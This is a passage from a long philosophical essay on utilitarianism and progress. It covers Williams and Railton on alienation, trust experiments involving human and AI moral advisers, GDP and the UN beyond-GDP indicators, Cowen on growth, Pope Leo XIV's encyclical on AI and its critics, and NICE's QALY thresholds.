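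Williams argues that a consistent utilitarian can't give much weight to the misery George would feel if he took the job. George would be miserable because he thought he had done wrong, and by utilitarian standards he would be mistaken. Suppose most people in a society can't bear the sight of a harmless minority. A utilitarian who counts such feelings at full strength may have to favour removing the minority. If he discounts them because they rest on an error, he should discount George's feelings too. George would also have to weigh his conviction as an unpleasant sensation, which means he would no longer be treating it as a conviction.

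All this is more convincing about Jim's reluctance to kill than about George's refusal. If George wants less chemical and biological warfare, then taking the job and working slowly serves his own project, and the calculation doesn't alienate him from it. His refusal makes sense only if he is also committed to not doing such work himself, even if someone else will. Many people have commitments like this. A doctor who refuses to assist at an execution, for example, rarely thinks her refusal will stop it. But the utilitarian can fairly ask why George's commitment should count for more than the people whom the faster research might kill.

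Deep commitments can also be bad. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, points out that people often form them when young, in a particular family and class, and lose autonomy if they never examine them. He adds that women's demands for greater equality have disrupted many men's life projects. A theory that protected such projects from disruption would favour people who already benefit from the existing order.

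### One thought too many

Williams returned to the subject in "Persons, Character and Morality", an essay in his 1981 collection *Moral Luck*. Suppose a man can rescue only one of two people in equal danger, and one of them is his wife. He reflects that she is his wife, and that in situations of this kind it is permissible to save one's wife. Williams wrote that this man has had "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that he would act on the first thought alone.

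He rescues her either way, so the complaint can only be about his attitude. His extra thought isn't a calculation. Critics use the phrase against utilitarians, as Chappell (2023) notes in *The Alienation Objection*, but it applies to anyone who checks with impartial morality before acting out of love. Railton gives an example that involves no maximising. Helen has supported her friend Lisa through a long depression. When Lisa tries to thank her, Helen says that Lisa deserved it, that it was the least she could do after all Lisa had done, and that they had agreed to stick together. Lisa might well find this chilling, although Helen's reasons are duty and reciprocity.

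### Juan, Linda and the well

Railton defends consequentialism by comparing two husbands. John takes wonderful care of his wife, Anne. He explains that people should help each other when they are specially well placed to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else. Anne could reasonably be hurt by this explanation. Juan says that he loves Linda and that it means a lot to him to do things for her. He says more only when a friend presses him about all the needier people he could be helping. He then adds that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs, and that those who try to save it by themselves burn out.

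Juan is what Railton calls a sophisticated consequentialist. He wants his life to do as much good as possible, but he doesn't try to work out at every turn what would do the most good. He helps Linda because he loves her, and he would try to live differently if he stopped believing his life was morally defensible.

Railton relies here on the distinction between a criterion and a decision procedure, but Juan goes further than a utilitarian who merely follows rules of thumb, because he has goals that are not utilitarian. Railton compares such a person to a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. The player learns, on a professional's advice, to care about the play itself, and he wins more. He would have dropped the new attitude if it had not worked, but his enjoyment of the game is sincere.

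In Railton's hardest case, Juan and Linda live apart and normally meet every other week. One week she seems low, and he makes an extra trip to see her. The fare could have paid for Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton supposes that the well would have done more good, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness and Juan's guilt, and that Juan knows this. He concludes that Juan acts wrongly in going to see her, but may be right to be the sort of man who goes. If Juan were able to stay at home and donate the money, he would be less devoted to Linda. He might also become more cynical and self-centred, and do less good over his life.

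Railton softens this awkward verdict by explaining that "wrong" here means only that a better act was available, which leaves open whether anyone should blame Juan. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, object that relationships differ in the conditions that govern them as well as in their motives, and that Juan's marriage is subject to a consequentialist condition even if he never thinks about it.

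Railton had replied in advance that nearly all commitments are conditional. A man devoted to both his wife and his child can't put both first, yet he may love each for their own sake. This is true, but the condition matters, as Railton concedes in a footnote about hedonists. Most people would accept a marriage that would end if one partner became cruel, but fewer would want one that would end if the husband found a sufficiently better use for his time.

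Railton's reply also doesn't give George what Williams wanted for him. If a George who could bring himself to take the job would be a worse man in other ways and do less good in the long run, the sophisticated consequentialist can approve of the character that leads the actual George to refuse. But she still has to say that he ought to have taken the job on this occasion.

### Caring about each person directly

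The philosopher Michael Stocker used the term "moral schizophrenia" for the gap between the reasons people accept in theory and the reasons that move them. Juan has such a gap because his theory is about the general good but he acts for Linda's sake. Chappell tries to close the gap with what he calls the subsumption strategy, which extends his answer about Connie and the poison victims to everyday motives. On this view, the moral reason to visit a friend in hospital is that the visit would cheer him up. The visitor can act on this reason without thinking about the general good. If somebody else needs him more, he has a stronger reason, of the same personal kind, to help that person.

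If this is right, the hospital case no longer seems much of a problem for utilitarians. The case of the drowning wife is harder, because she presumably wants her husband to be partial to her. He can now save her out of concern for her, but in theory he has just as much reason to be concerned for the stranger. Chappell suggests that impartiality may require people to care more about strangers rather than less about those they love, because we tend to ignore strangers and so underrate them. Even so, if the stranger stood to gain slightly more from the rescue, the husband would have more reason to save the stranger.

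Chappell also accepts that the strategy doesn't cover hobbies and sports, which he thinks are valuable only for the happiness or company they bring. More importantly for George's case, Chappell answers only the worry that utilitarianism *invalidates* ordinary motives. He treats the worry that it too easily *overrides* people's projects as a separate objection about how much morality may demand. George's concern for the victims of chemical weapons may therefore be valid by Chappell's standards, but a utilitarian will still tell him to take the laboratory job.

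### A theory that recommends its own disappearance

If people do more good when they don't think like utilitarians, then by utilitarian standards they should stop thinking like utilitarians, and perhaps stop believing in utilitarianism. Philosophers call a theory with this property self-effacing. Williams predicted that utilitarianism's fate was "to usher itself from the scene".

One of Williams's reasons concerns conflict. A strict utilitarian will always take the least bad step needed to prevent the worst outcome, so an opponent who knows this can keep raising the stakes. The utilitarian can justify each further step, but the escalation as a whole is disastrous. People with a settled disposition to stop short, even when stopping looks worse, have a better chance of limiting the damage. This is a utilitarian argument against utilitarian habits of mind, and Williams thought such arguments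 might show that the best world would be one in which nobody accepted the theory. He left open whether this would make utilitarianism unacceptable or merely mean that no one ought to accept it.

Railton thinks Williams exaggerates how far consequentialist thinking would have to disappear, but he considers an extreme case. If an all-knowing demon would inflict unspeakable punishments on humanity unless people followed a Kantian morality, consequentialists would have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton denies that this would refute consequentialism, because whether a theory is true is a different question from whether believing it does good. Some philosophers reply that teaching a moral theory openly must never violate the theory itself. Railton answers that this requirement begs the question, since it exempts the teaching of moral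 theories from being judged by its results.

He seems to be right that a criterion can be true even if people do better not to consult it. A surgeon may operate better if she doesn't think about the death rate for the operation, but the figure is still accurate. But people usually want a moral theory to help them decide what to do, and a criterion that George shouldn't consult can't help him decide whether to take the job.

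If most people are better off without the theory, those who keep it may also have to deceive the rest. Smart held that utilitarians should praise and blame people according to the effects of doing so. Williams objected that blame works largely because the people blamed think it is about whether they deserve it. Those who blame others only for the effects have to hide this from everyone else. Railton answers that no way of making decisions can guarantee that its spread will never lead to manipulation. He may be right, but here the deception is part of how blame is meant to work. Self-effacement is a much smaller problem for Juan. He can explain his whole outlook to a friend, and Railton thinks Linda would not be sad to overhear it.

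### Whom people trust

Williams also claimed that many of the qualities people prize in one another are not utilitarian. The psychologists Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) later tested a version of this claim in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*. They used the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a man to his death in front of it. Participants generally trusted people who refused to push him more than people who would push, both in their ratings and in a game where they chose how much to entrust to a partner. The distrust was weaker if the utilitarian said that the decision had been very difficult, so being torn apparently matters to onlookers even though it made no difference to the verdicts of Chappell's utilitarian.

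In the Edge discussion *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put to Crockett the natural explanation that a consequentialist might, in some circumstances, decide to break the rules in dealing with you. In later research, people judged someone who put the greater good above special obligations to be a worse friend but a better political leader.

Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, offer the less flattering explanation that people trust those who agree with them. Their 930 participants saw partners' answers to a dilemma, then decided how many of 10 credits to give them. In the dilemma, a doctor could save a room of patients from leaking gas by diverting it towards a single soldier. Participants who would divert the gas themselves gave about 2.7 credits more to a utilitarian partner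 than to one who refused. Those who would not divert it gave the utilitarian about 1.5 credits less. Most participants favoured diverting the gas, so utilitarians received more credits overall.

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, added machines to the comparison, in four studies of 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. In the first two, with 1,008 and 1,030 participants, people read a dilemma, saw advice from either a human expert or an AI adviser, and rated how trustworthy the adviser was. They trusted the AI less than the human for the same advice, with standardised effects of 0.12 and 0.29. (The researchers had planned their samples around an effect of 0.3, which they describe as small to medium.)

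Utilitarian advice also lowered trust, but not in every case. In the first study, participants trusted the utilitarian adviser less when the death was the means of saving the others, as when someone smothers a crying baby so that soldiers won't find a group in hiding. They trusted the utilitarian adviser more when the death was only a side effect. In the second study, advisers who gave non-utilitarian advice had an advantage in trust of 0.42, whether the question was about killing one person to save several or about helping strangers instead of someone close. Much of this advantage reflected participants' disagreement with the utilitarian advice. After Myers and Everett allowed for participants' own opinions, the advantage disappeared in the cases about helping strangers and was 0.11 in the killing cases, compared with 0.63 for agreeing with the adviser.

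Their last study, with 377 people, used a version of Jim's dilemma. An armed man has planted explosives in a small company, and James can save five colleagues only by killing another at random. Participants compared four advisers across three versions of the story:

- one always told him to kill
- one always told him not to
- one changed from no to yes only when about 1,000 people were at risk
- one changed from no to yes only when James became Julie

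Participants put the most trust in the adviser who always refused, ahead of the one whose advice depended on the numbers. When asked which adviser was most likely to be an AI, 48.5 per cent chose the one who always said to kill. The most common choice for the human was the one who always refused, at 38.2 per cent. Random guessing would have given each adviser 25 per cent.

People's distrust of utilitarians is weak evidence that utilitarians are untrustworthy. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* reports a study in which participants also played the partner who can keep or return the money. Those who refused to sacrifice one person to save several seemed more trustworthy than those who accepted, but were not. Distrust is even weaker evidence about what Jim should do, because the captives want him to shoot, whatever that might suggest about his trustworthiness.

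A utilitarian still has to take the distrust seriously, because being distrusted makes it harder to do good. This gives her another reason to become more like Juan. But the distrust doesn't support Williams's own claim, which was about what calculating does to the person who calculates, and none of these experiments measured that.

### An adviser with no commitments

An AI system may have no projects or convictions of its own. If so, Williams's argument doesn't apply to it, because maximising utility can't alienate it from them. People do seem to make some allowance for machines. In Myers and Everett's second study, participants' distrust of advisers who recommended killing was stronger for humans than for AI, after allowing for agreement with the advice. Myers and Everett also cite earlier work in which people blamed an AI less than a human for a utilitarian decision, possibly because they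 expected an AI to decide that way. They suggest that an AI adviser could usefully raise options that a human would avoid mentioning for fear of looking bad.

This exempts the machine from the objection, but not the people who design it or act on its advice. Suppose Jim asked an AI adviser what to do, and shot a captive because it gave the utilitarian answer. Everyone's projects would still have passed through him as Williams described, though he wouldn't have done the arithmetic himself. Williams thought that a person in Jim's position should, if there were time, try to understand his reluctance instead of discounting it or adding it to the sum. An adviser might help him do that, or make it easier to skip. Participants in the first two studies by Myers and Everett held people responsible for acting on a machine's advice. They blamed a person more for following an AI's advice than for following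 the same advice from a human, by 0.22 in one study and 0.11 in the other.

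## Economic growth and efficiency as measures of progress

A century before Williams worried about people who do the calculating themselves, the Russian novelist Fyodor Dostoevsky wrote about people whose good someone else has calculated for them. Two of his characters reject progress even if it delivers everything its supporters promise.

### The Underground Man and Ivan Karamazov

The Underground Man, the narrator of *Notes from Underground* (1864), is a spiteful retired civil servant. He argues against radicals who expected science to discover people's true interests, after which everyone would sensibly act on them. He imagines the results printed in a table, like logarithms. At first he complains that lists of human advantages, drawn from averages in statistics and economic formulas, include prosperity, freedom and peace but leave out choosing for oneself, even when the choice is stupid.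 The people making the lists could answer this omission objection by adding free choice. He anticipates that reply, and says that if the table predicted his defiance as well, a man would go mad on purpose to prove that he was a man and not a piano key. This is the attitude objection, because he now objects to being calculated at all, and a better calculation would not satisfy him.

The behaviour of Dostoevsky's Underground Man makes his view less persuasive, since he has a bad liver and refuses out of spite to see a doctor. Most people accept clean water without feeling that it turns them into what he calls piano keys, played by forces outside their control. His objection is stronger against a planner who enforces a table of human interests than against a statistician who only publishes one.

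In *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan collects stories of cruelty to children. He asks his brother Alyosha, a novice monk, whether he would agree to design human destiny so that everyone is happy in the end, if he had to torture one small child to death to do it. Alyosha says he would not. Ivan's real quarrel is with God, whose final harmony he doesn't deny but refuses to accept if it requires such suffering.

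Ivan's argument is the trade-off objection. He grants that the harmony is complete, so the total leaves nothing out, but the child still gets nothing in return. Scanlon could justify rescuing Jones from the transmitter room by saying that a viewer's enjoyment is irrelevant to whether to end severe pain, but it would be odd to say the same about the lasting happiness of the human race. Anyone who agrees with Alyosha therefore seems to believe in a limit that holds however large the total benefit is.

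Alyosha can refuse to torture the child, but a finance minister rarely has such a choice. Some children will die under any budget, and more may die if growth is slower. Much of the defence of growth depends on whether slower growth does lead to more child deaths.

### How statisticians build GDP

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. The word "final" prevents double counting. If a farmer sells wheat to a baker for 1 and the baker sells the bread for 3, the country has produced bread worth 3, not goods worth 4. Statisticians can reach this figure by adding up the value that each producer adds (1 from the farmer and 2 from the baker) or the incomes that people earn from production. They can also add up spending:

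GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

Here C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government spending on goods and services, and X − M is exports minus imports. Economic growth is the rise in GDP, adjusted for price changes.

Suppose two parents each look after their own child, unpaid. They agree to swap children during the day, and each pays the other 30,000 a year for childcare. Each now earns 30,000 and spends 30,000, so GDP rises by 60,000. The children get no more care, and neither family has any more money. If the government taxes the wages, both families are worse off.

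National accounts leave out most services that households produce for themselves. Statisticians exclude them because unpaid care has no price and because, if cooking dinner at home counted as production, hardly anyone would count as unemployed. But the exclusion means that a country can raise its GDP by moving care from homes into the market, whether or not the care gets better.

GDP also leaves out leisure, damage to forests and rivers, and who gets the income. Utilitarians also object that it gives equal weight to every dollar rather than to everyone's welfare. A rich man's second yacht adds more to GDP than a village's first supply of medicine, though the medicine does more for welfare.

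Simon Kuznets, who led the work on the first official estimates of US national income, warned that a nation's welfare "can scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income" (quoted in the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts*, 2026). He also pointed out, in his 1934 report to the US Senate, that income figures don't show how exhausting or unpleasant the income was to earn.

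The expert group gives examples of economies growing while other goods declined. GDP per person rose strongly in North America between 2000 and 2020, but healthy life expectancy stagnated from the early 2010s and began to fall before the pandemic. In East Africa, incomes rose while biodiversity declined. These comparisons show that GDP is a poor guide to health and nature, but not that the pursuit of growth caused the losses. Governments also do not simply maximise GDP. They limit working hours, pay pensions and prevent building in national parks, which they would have little reason to do if output were their only aim. The omission objection applies where a government gives up something like clean air because only output appears in its targets.

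### From capabilities to 31 indicators

Amartya Sen proposed measuring what people are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities. Someone who fasts and someone who starves eat equally little, but the first could eat. A wheelchair user may need much more money than her neighbour to get to work, so equal incomes can leave them with unequal capabilities. Since capabilities are a kind of freedom, Sen's approach answers the Underground Man's complaint that the calculators forgot about choice, though he would presumably still object to being measured.

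Sen has declined to fix a single list of capabilities or weights for them, and wants public discussion to settle both. Nussbaum did draw up a list of ten. She holds that a society should bring everyone up to a threshold in each, and that it can't make up for a shortfall in one by supplying more of another. Her version therefore limits trade-offs as well as correcting omissions.

The United Nations Development Programme turned part of Sen's idea into a single number in 1990. Its Human Development Index gives each country a score between 0 and 1 for life expectancy (H), education (E) and income per person (I), and combines them:

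HDI = (H × E × I)^(1/3)

The life expectancy score is (years − 20) ÷ 65. The income score depends on the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar raises it less in a rich country than in a poor one.

Although the three scores have equal weight, the formula implies a price for a year of life. In a country with a life expectancy of 60 and an income of $1,500 per person, a rise of about $110 in income offsets the loss of a year of life expectancy and keeps the index unchanged. In a country with a life expectancy of 80 and an income of $50,000, it takes about $5,600. The implied price is about fifty times as high in the richer country, though nobody at the UN chose that ratio. The gap is much smaller as a share of income, at about 7 per cent in the poorer country and 11 per cent in the richer one, and $110 does more good where people are poor. Even so, the formula can record progress in a country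 where people are dying younger if incomes rise a little. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP calls equal weighting easy to communicate but "essentially arbitrary".

The UN Secretary-General appointed this group in May 2025, at the request of member states. Its report proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators, nearly half of which are already in the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They include healthy life expectancy, loneliness, greenhouse gas emissions and the share of wealth owned by the richest 1 per cent. Another is the proportion of time people spend on unpaid domestic and care work. With that indicator, the two parents' swap would at least show up as a fall in unpaid care alongside the rise in GDP.

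A dashboard doesn't weigh its indicators against each other, so it can't show whether a country is better off overall when some rise and others fall. The group admits that GDP's narrowness is also a strength, because a single figure is easy to communicate and compare. Its members considered a headline number that would start with household income and reduce it in countries where inequality was above a fixed reference level. They also considered a broader version with further deductions for poor health or a poor environment, but they could not agree on either version. They point out that even combining income with inequality requires a judgement about how much inequality matters.

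The group also says that torture, forced disappearances and extrajudicial killings can't be meaningfully reduced to metrics, and that its indicators need legal and institutional safeguards alongside them. This matters more for Ivan's objection than any of the 31 indicators, because an index that deducted points for torture would still let a government make up the points on other measures.

Governments have not settled the matter either. The United Nations (2026) received more than 160 submissions for a paper it circulated in September. According to the paper, some contributors wanted no headline number, others wanted a few, and others wanted a single composite index. Talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia to negotiate a General Assembly resolution. Mexico has mapped 21 of the 31 indicators, and the United Kingdom tracks 59 well-being indicators of its own.

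### Income, poverty and child deaths

In poor countries, growth brings more than extra goods, though critics of GDP sometimes write as if it didn't. Gregg reports in *Industrial Policy?* that the number of people living on less than $1.90 a day fell from 1.9 billion in 1990 to 650 million in 2018. On UN estimates, more than 90 of every 1,000 children born in 1990 would die before the age of five, compared with fewer than 40 now. The rate is still above 60 in low-income countries, compared with about 5 in high-income ones.

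Lower child mortality in rich countries doesn't prove that income saves children, because healthier populations may also earn more. In *Wealthier is Healthier* (1996), the economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers tried to isolate the effect of income by using income changes that child health was unlikely to have caused, such as those following shifts in a country's export and import prices. They estimated that a 10 per cent rise in income lowers infant and child mortality in developing countries by 2 to 4 per cent in the long run. By their calculation, poor economic performance in the 1980s accounted for more than half a million child deaths in 1990 alone.

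The demographer Samuel Preston found in 1975 that people at a given level of income were living much longer than they had a few decades before. He attributed only 10 to 25 per cent of the world's gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s to rising incomes, and the rest to other causes such as better medicine and public health. A defender of growth can answer that rich economies paid for much of the research. But a government that wants fewer children to die would still do better to buy vaccines than to wait for GDP to rise.

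In 2026, more than 350 signatories, including the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Thomas Piketty, endorsed a "Roadmap for Eradicating Poverty Beyond Growth" that relies on global redistribution. In *Three hundred fifty economists just told the poor to stop waiting*, Callais and Vincent Geloso reply that about 80 per cent of people lived in extreme poverty two hundred years ago and fewer than 10 per cent do now, mainly because of growth. Progress has stalled in much of sub-Saharan Africa, they argue, because many countries there have grown so little. This is good evidence that very poor countries need growth, but much weaker evidence about whether a rich country should put growth ahead of leisure or equality, and the two sides often seem to have different countries in mind.

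### Cowen's case for maximising growth

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks rich countries should maximise growth too. In a 2019 Cato Unbound essay about his book *Stubborn Attachments*, he says we should have only two fixed commitments in social philosophy, to sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights.

Cowen's argument relies on compound growth. A country that grows by 1 per cent a year is 2.7 times as rich after a century, and one that grows by 2 per cent is 7.2 times as rich. He compares growth to the Crusonia plant, an imaginary crop that keeps producing more of itself. *A Human Rights Case for Economic Growth*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, explains that the plant's fruits eventually become worth so much that small differences between it and other plants stop mattering. By this reasoning, a policy that looks kinder today but permanently slows growth will look worse and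 worse over time.

This would matter less if people in the distant future counted for less. Economists often discount later benefits, and at a rate of 5 per cent a year, preventing one death now counts for as much as preventing about 131 deaths a century from now. Cowen rejects such discounting. According to Econlib's *How important is economic growth*, he also assumes that greater wealth generally makes people happier and that the right values are mostly utilitarian, with some basic human rights added. He defines wealth to include leisure and a clean environment.

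With that definition, Cowen avoids many of the usual complaints about GDP. When the two parents pay each other, they add nothing to wealth in his sense, and a country that poisons its rivers may be getting poorer. But no statistical office publishes the figure he wants to maximise, and a government that follows his advice will probably track GDP instead.

Econlib's *Stubborn Detachments* quotes Cowen's "Principle of Growth Plus Rights", which holds that inviolable human rights should constrain the pursuit of growth. These rights have to be "pretty close to absolute", in a phrase Schwarz (2019) quotes from Cowen's book. Cowen can side with Alyosha because torturing a child violates her rights, however much growth it would bring.

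Cowen's view gives less protection to someone who is poor now and loses from a policy that violates no one's rights. Suppose a government cuts a benefit for disabled people and invests the money, and incomes are higher for centuries as a result. The people who gain will be richer than the people who lose, perhaps many times over. Under the priority view that Parfit defended, gains to better-off people count for less, which could justify keeping the benefit, though not if enough future people gain from the cut. A stronger set of rights, including a right to a decent minimum, would protect the claimants directly, but it would also rule out more of the growth that Cowen wants.

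The Cato Institute's review of Cowen's *Stubborn Attachments* disputes that people's welfare can be added into a total. It cites Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule can turn everybody's rankings of three or more options into a consistent ranking for society while meeting several conditions that most people find reasonable. The reviewer adds that no one can scientifically compare one person's utility with another's, and finds Cowen's constant use of "we" annoying. These are fair objections to fine-grained claims about what society wants, but they weaken Cowen's main comparison less, since almost everyone would prefer to be born into the much richer of two societies if both respected their rights.

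### Magnifica Humanitas

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV brought these complaints together in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching) about artificial intelligence. Leo XIV (2026) borrows Pope Francis's term "technocratic paradigm" for letting efficiency, control and profit alone decide personal, social and economic questions. He thinks this paradigm reduces people to cogs and that AI can spread it faster.

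Like the UN group, Leo wants measures to complement GDP, and he makes a similar point about software. He argues that every tool embodies choices and priorities in what it measures, ignores and optimises. The designers of an AI system have therefore already made moral decisions, so it is not enough to ask whether people use it for good purposes. A bank might, for example, use a model to rank loan applicants by their predicted chance of repaying. If the model takes a criminal conviction into account but has no information about what the applicant has done since leaving prison, she starts at a disadvantage whatever the bank intends. Leo observes that automated systems lack any understanding of mercy, or of the hope that people can change. He also thinks that results that look neutral and objective are hard to challenge, so the people they exclude may find that nobody is answerable for the decision.

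This is the omission objection, and the bank could partly answer it by including the missing information. It could also give the applicant an explanation and a right of appeal, which Leo thinks should be available when algorithms affect access to credit or jobs.

His version of the trade-off objection concerns transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings through technology, and posthumanism, which in its more radical forms looks forward to humanity surpassing itself. Some people would go further and give the future to happier machines. Leo writes that if we treat the human being as something to perfect or surpass, it becomes easier to accept that some lives are less useful or less worthy. People may then begin to justify "necessary sacrifices" by the most vulnerable in the name of progress, the same words Ivan's architect would have used. This is a prediction about how people will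 come to think, and Leo gives no evidence for it in this passage. People can want to improve human bodies without despising those who have not been improved. Vaccination, for example, improves on the human immune system, and its supporters have generally wanted everybody to have it.

Leo also makes the attitude objection. He says that when efficiency becomes the ultimate measure of value, people are tempted to see themselves as "a project to be optimized" rather than as persons in relationship with others. This resembles what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which a simple metric replaces a person's own richer values. Leo warns that if technology advances without moral and social progress, people may also come to judge one another mainly by the results they produce. Like the Underground Man, he believes that nobody can calculate a person's future, but his reasons are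 freedom, relationships and the grace of God rather than spite.

### Which claims need the theology

Someone who doesn't believe in God can accept much of this. The claim that designers build priorities into their tools is about engineering, and the principle that someone must answer for a decision is familiar from law. The UN expert group, which includes many economists, reached much the same view of GDP without any theology, and added that it would be "myopic" to judge AI by its contribution to GDP alone. Leo also makes a secular point about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, when he says that a more moral AI is not enough if only a few people decide what its morality is.

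Other claims do depend on faith. Leo holds that human beings are called to become "more than human" through God's grace, not technology. Without that belief, he has no authentic way of surpassing human nature to contrast with the false one. The encyclical also grounds human dignity in the image of God. Kant grounds it in autonomy, a secular alternative, but his account has trouble with newborn babies and people with severe dementia, who can't give laws to themselves. The image of God covers everyone, which is an advantage for those who believe in it.

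Leo writes that humanity often flourishes through its limitations, because illness, failure and loss can teach compassion and bring people closer together. That is sometimes true, and people can see it without religious belief. It doesn't follow that a world with less illness would contain less compassion. Leo doesn't claim that it would, and he accepts that it is right to relieve suffering.

Leo also argues that it is always a mistake to make any single dimension of human life absolute, and compares this to one species spreading through an ecosystem at the expense of the others. The argument is persuasive against making intelligence or output absolute. A utilitarian could agree, because her idea of welfare already includes affection, friendship and whatever else makes a life go well. Leo's comparison therefore counts against anyone who measures welfare by something narrower, but not against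 her theory.

### Replies from economists and others

Most economists who replied objected to Leo's policies, not to his view of persons. In Arab News' *AI is no match for the marvels of humanity*, Michael Strain welcomes the emphasis on each person's dignity, but wishes Leo had spent more time on what AI could do for medicine, education and living standards, and had shown more faith in markets.

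Abbott (2026), in *Markets, AI, and Human Flourishing*, accuses Leo of confusing moral ends with economic means. When a machine replaces a worker, the loss is easier to see than the lower prices and new businesses that follow, because these come later and reach many people a little at a time. Abbott argues that the poor often gain most from cheaper goods, since they spend a larger share of their income on necessities. If regulation slows AI tutoring or legal advice, the rich will keep paying for human tutors and lawyers.

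This turns the language of sacrifice against Leo, who says that caution may sometimes require a slower pace. If AI would make a treatment cheap enough for poor countries, delay also has victims, who are just as real even if nobody can identify them. Leo could answer that failing to speed up a benefit is different from imposing a loss. Dismissing a worker may differ in this way from not yet being able to treat a patient. But the difference is little comfort to the patient, and anyone who cares about the vulnerable has to consider both the patient and the worker.

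In ITIF's *The Pope’s AI Encyclical Marks the Triumph of Social Capitalism Over Neoliberalism* (2026), Robert Atkinson, who founded the technology think tank, argues that people are poor because too little is produced, not because the rich take too much. He asks whether a wage of 40 cents an hour from a company with a 4 per cent profit rate is fairer than $40 an hour from one with 8 per cent. He thinks wages were low a century ago because workers had so little technology. He would rather have self-driving lorries collect rubbish, because the work is physically hard.

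Atkinson is convincing about wages, but a well-paid worker can still have a manager who treats her as a cog, so higher productivity doesn't settle that complaint. He is also somewhat unfair to Leo's text. He cuts short a sentence about how people mature through their limits, then asks whether the pope really believes that illness is an inherent part of being a child of God. Three sentences after the one he cuts short, Leo endorses efforts to relieve suffering. Atkinson also reads Leo as wanting the government to guarantee that no one will ever lose a job to AI. Leo does ask for "verifiable measures" to protect employment whenever employers introduce AI, which could be very restrictive, but he also asks for retraining and help with changing jobs, which would be pointless if no one ever had to change jobs.

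They also disagree about inequality. Leo says that wealth is increasingly concentrated and that inequality is widening within and between countries. Atkinson answers that the global Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, has fallen over the last few decades. He is right about income inequality across the world's population, which fell largely because China and India grew fast. This counts against Leo's claim that inequality between countries is widening, but it doesn't contradict his claims about wealth or about inequality within countries.

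Other critics think that Leo underestimates AI. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) argues that retraining suits small-scale unemployment but would not be enough for job losses on the scale that AI companies hope for. *The Grand Humbling*, from the pro-pope newsletter Letters from Leo, reports a complaint by the former White House adviser Dean Ball that Leo avoids the "grand humbling" of building machines that think better than people. Leo has a partial answer, which The Libertarian Catholic praises. He writes that a person's value doesn't depend on what they achieve or produce. If so, no machine can lower it by achieving more. Ball's question about where people will find meaning is harder to answer, since many now find it in work that machines may do better, and Leo himself insists that work is more than a way to earn a living.

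## Health care rationed by quality-adjusted life years

GDP counts a medicine at its price, whether or not it works. Health economists measure what the medicine does for patients in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health. A year in poorer health counts for less, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death. This lets a health service compare a hip operation, which makes life better, with a cancer drug, which makes it longer.

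### Where the health weights come from

Researchers get the weights by asking people to make imaginary choices. In the time trade-off, an interviewer describes a state of health and asks someone to imagine living in it for ten years and then dying. The interviewer then offers a shorter life in full health, and varies its length until the person finds the two equally good. Someone who settles on six years gives the state a weight of 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. In the standard gamble, the alternative to living in the state is a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills at once. If the person finds the two equally good when p is 0.6, the weight is 0.6. The gamble tends to produce higher weights, probably because many people dislike risking their lives and so demand good odds.

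Nobody could run these interviews for every illness, so most studies use a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. Patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version has three levels for each, which makes 243 possible states, and the newer one has five levels and 3,125 states. A sample of the general public, rather than the patients, then values some of the states, and statisticians estimate the rest. Some states have weights below 0 because the public judged them worse than death.

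These choices affect which treatments patients can have. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the National Health Service (NHS) in England should pay for new medicines, has recently moved to the five-level version. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warns on behalf of the drug industry that this could restrict access to medicines that improve life without extending it. If a new set of weights rates poor health closer to full health, the same improvement counts for fewer QALYs.

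### NICE and its threshold

The QALYs gained from a treatment are the patient's total with it minus their total without it. Raising someone's quality-of-life weight from 0.5 to 0.7 for five years gains 1 QALY, as does giving a year of full health to someone who would otherwise have died. NICE divides the treatment's extra cost by the total QALYs gained across all patients to get a cost per QALY, which its committees compare with a threshold range.

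NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold used to be £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), a medicine had to cost less than £20,000 per QALY to be routinely recommended. Between £20,000 and £30,000, committees also considered factors such as uncertainty and how innovative the drug was. Above £30,000, the medicine did not count as cost-effective. In December 2025 NICE announced a new range of £25,000 to £35,000, which took effect in April 2026. This was the first increase in 20 years, according to the Office of Health Economics' *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold*.

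Ministers chose the new range, and NICE defends this by arguing that an elected government should decide how much a tax-funded service spends. The rise accompanied a deal to remove American tariffs on British medicines. In a blog post, *The £25,000 to £35,000 Answer*, occamresearch complains that the rise came from a trade negotiation and not from a review of what the NHS would have to give up. NICE already recommends 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluates, and expects the change to add three to five medicines a year. In November, Marshall (2026) reported manufacturers' estimate that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (*15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*).

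NICE can accept a higher threshold for very rare diseases, between £100,000 and £300,000 per QALY, because companies struggle to develop medicines and gather evidence for so few patients. Health economists have long disagreed about whether a rare disease should give someone a stronger claim than a common one.

### Dan, Eva and a £200,000 treatment

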